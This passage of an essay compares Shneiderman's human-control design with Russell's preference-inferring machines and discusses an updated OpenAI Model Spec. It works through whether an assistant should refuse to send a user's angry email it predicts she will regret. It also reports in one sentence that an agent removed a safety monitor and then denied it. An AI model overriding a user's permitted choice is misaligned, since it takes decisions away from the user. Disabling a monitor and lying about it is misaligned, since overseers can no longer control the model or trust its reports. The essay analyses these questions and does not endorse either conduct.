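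*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) proposes a way to set the boundary. The assistant infers what its user needs and decides whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent, but only under a standing *mandate* that the user can revoke. In the paper's example, the assistant notices a critical warning at the user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The work warning would normally come first, but not if the messages said that a child was on the way to the hospital. No simple ranking of senders would get both cases right, so the assistant has to make inferences, and the mandate limits how it may act on them. The proposal is theoretical, and Dias Ferreira, who works for the company Wyrde AI, reports no experiments.

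This is sensible advice for many products, but someone still has to decide which situation the machine is in. If the machine decides, the user's control depends on its inference again. If designers decide in advance, they will miss cases they did not foresee. The division also gives no answer when stakes and capabilities are both high. A machine whose plans nobody can follow is hard to supervise through an interface, and its mistakes about what people want could do the most damage. Designers would want both kinds of protection there. (Under a further proposal, from Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, people and AI would adapt to each other.)

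### When the machine thinks the person is wrong

A more pessimistic view is that the programs conflict whenever a machine calculates that a person is making a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant estimates an 80 percent chance that its user will regret sending an angry email. Sending it is worth −10 to her if she will regret it and 5 if she won't, and not sending it is worth 0.

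Sending the email without comment is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5, or −7. The assistant could warn her first. Suppose that half of the people who would regret sending the email change their minds after a warning, and everyone else insists. If she insists, the probability that she will regret it falls to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Sending is then worth −5, so a machine that weighed only these outcomes would refuse. If θ also included her wish to have the last word, like the robot-arm user's wish to steer, the machine would send the email only if it estimated that wish to be worth more than 5 to her. A tool on Shneiderman's plan would warn her and, if she insisted, send the email regardless of that estimate.

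Neither obeying nor refusing is always better. If the assistant is right about her, obeying after she insists loses her 5 on average. If the probability of regret should have been 0.2 before the warning, her insistence would lower it to 0.11, and refusing would lose her about 3.3. The pessimists are right that no interface removes this conflict, but it doesn't extend to the whole of both programs. Shneiderman accepts fixed limits such as the locked oven, and Russell's machine defers when it trusts a person's judgment. The two programs differ over mistakes that no designer foresaw and that only the machine believes it has found.

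### OpenAI's combination

The angry email comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announces a version that resembles both programs, whether or not OpenAI drew on either. This version treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, which makes them evidence, as they are for Russell. The model should also understand intentions and values that the instructions leave out.

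But human agency is one of the document's five basic values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to Shneiderman's aim.

OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that the user could regret the email and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads this as telling the model to warn people and then let them make their own mistakes. This is also Shneiderman's answer, though OpenAI applies it within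 firm limits that it sets for everyone.

The document also distinguishes between what the model may infer and what the user has to ask for. According to Newsroom America, the model should adapt its style to people's preferences. It may argue for a particular point of view if someone explicitly asks it to, but not just because it thinks they would like to hear it. The request is necessary because inferring what someone wants to hear could easily turn into flattery.

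A written principle is much weaker than a theorem or a switch. Mowshowitz complains that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

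The Model Spec also differs from Shneiderman on what users can see. According to Mowshowitz, it tells the model to use what it knows about a user in its answers silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but a user who doesn't know what the model has inferred about her will find it hard to correct those inferences.
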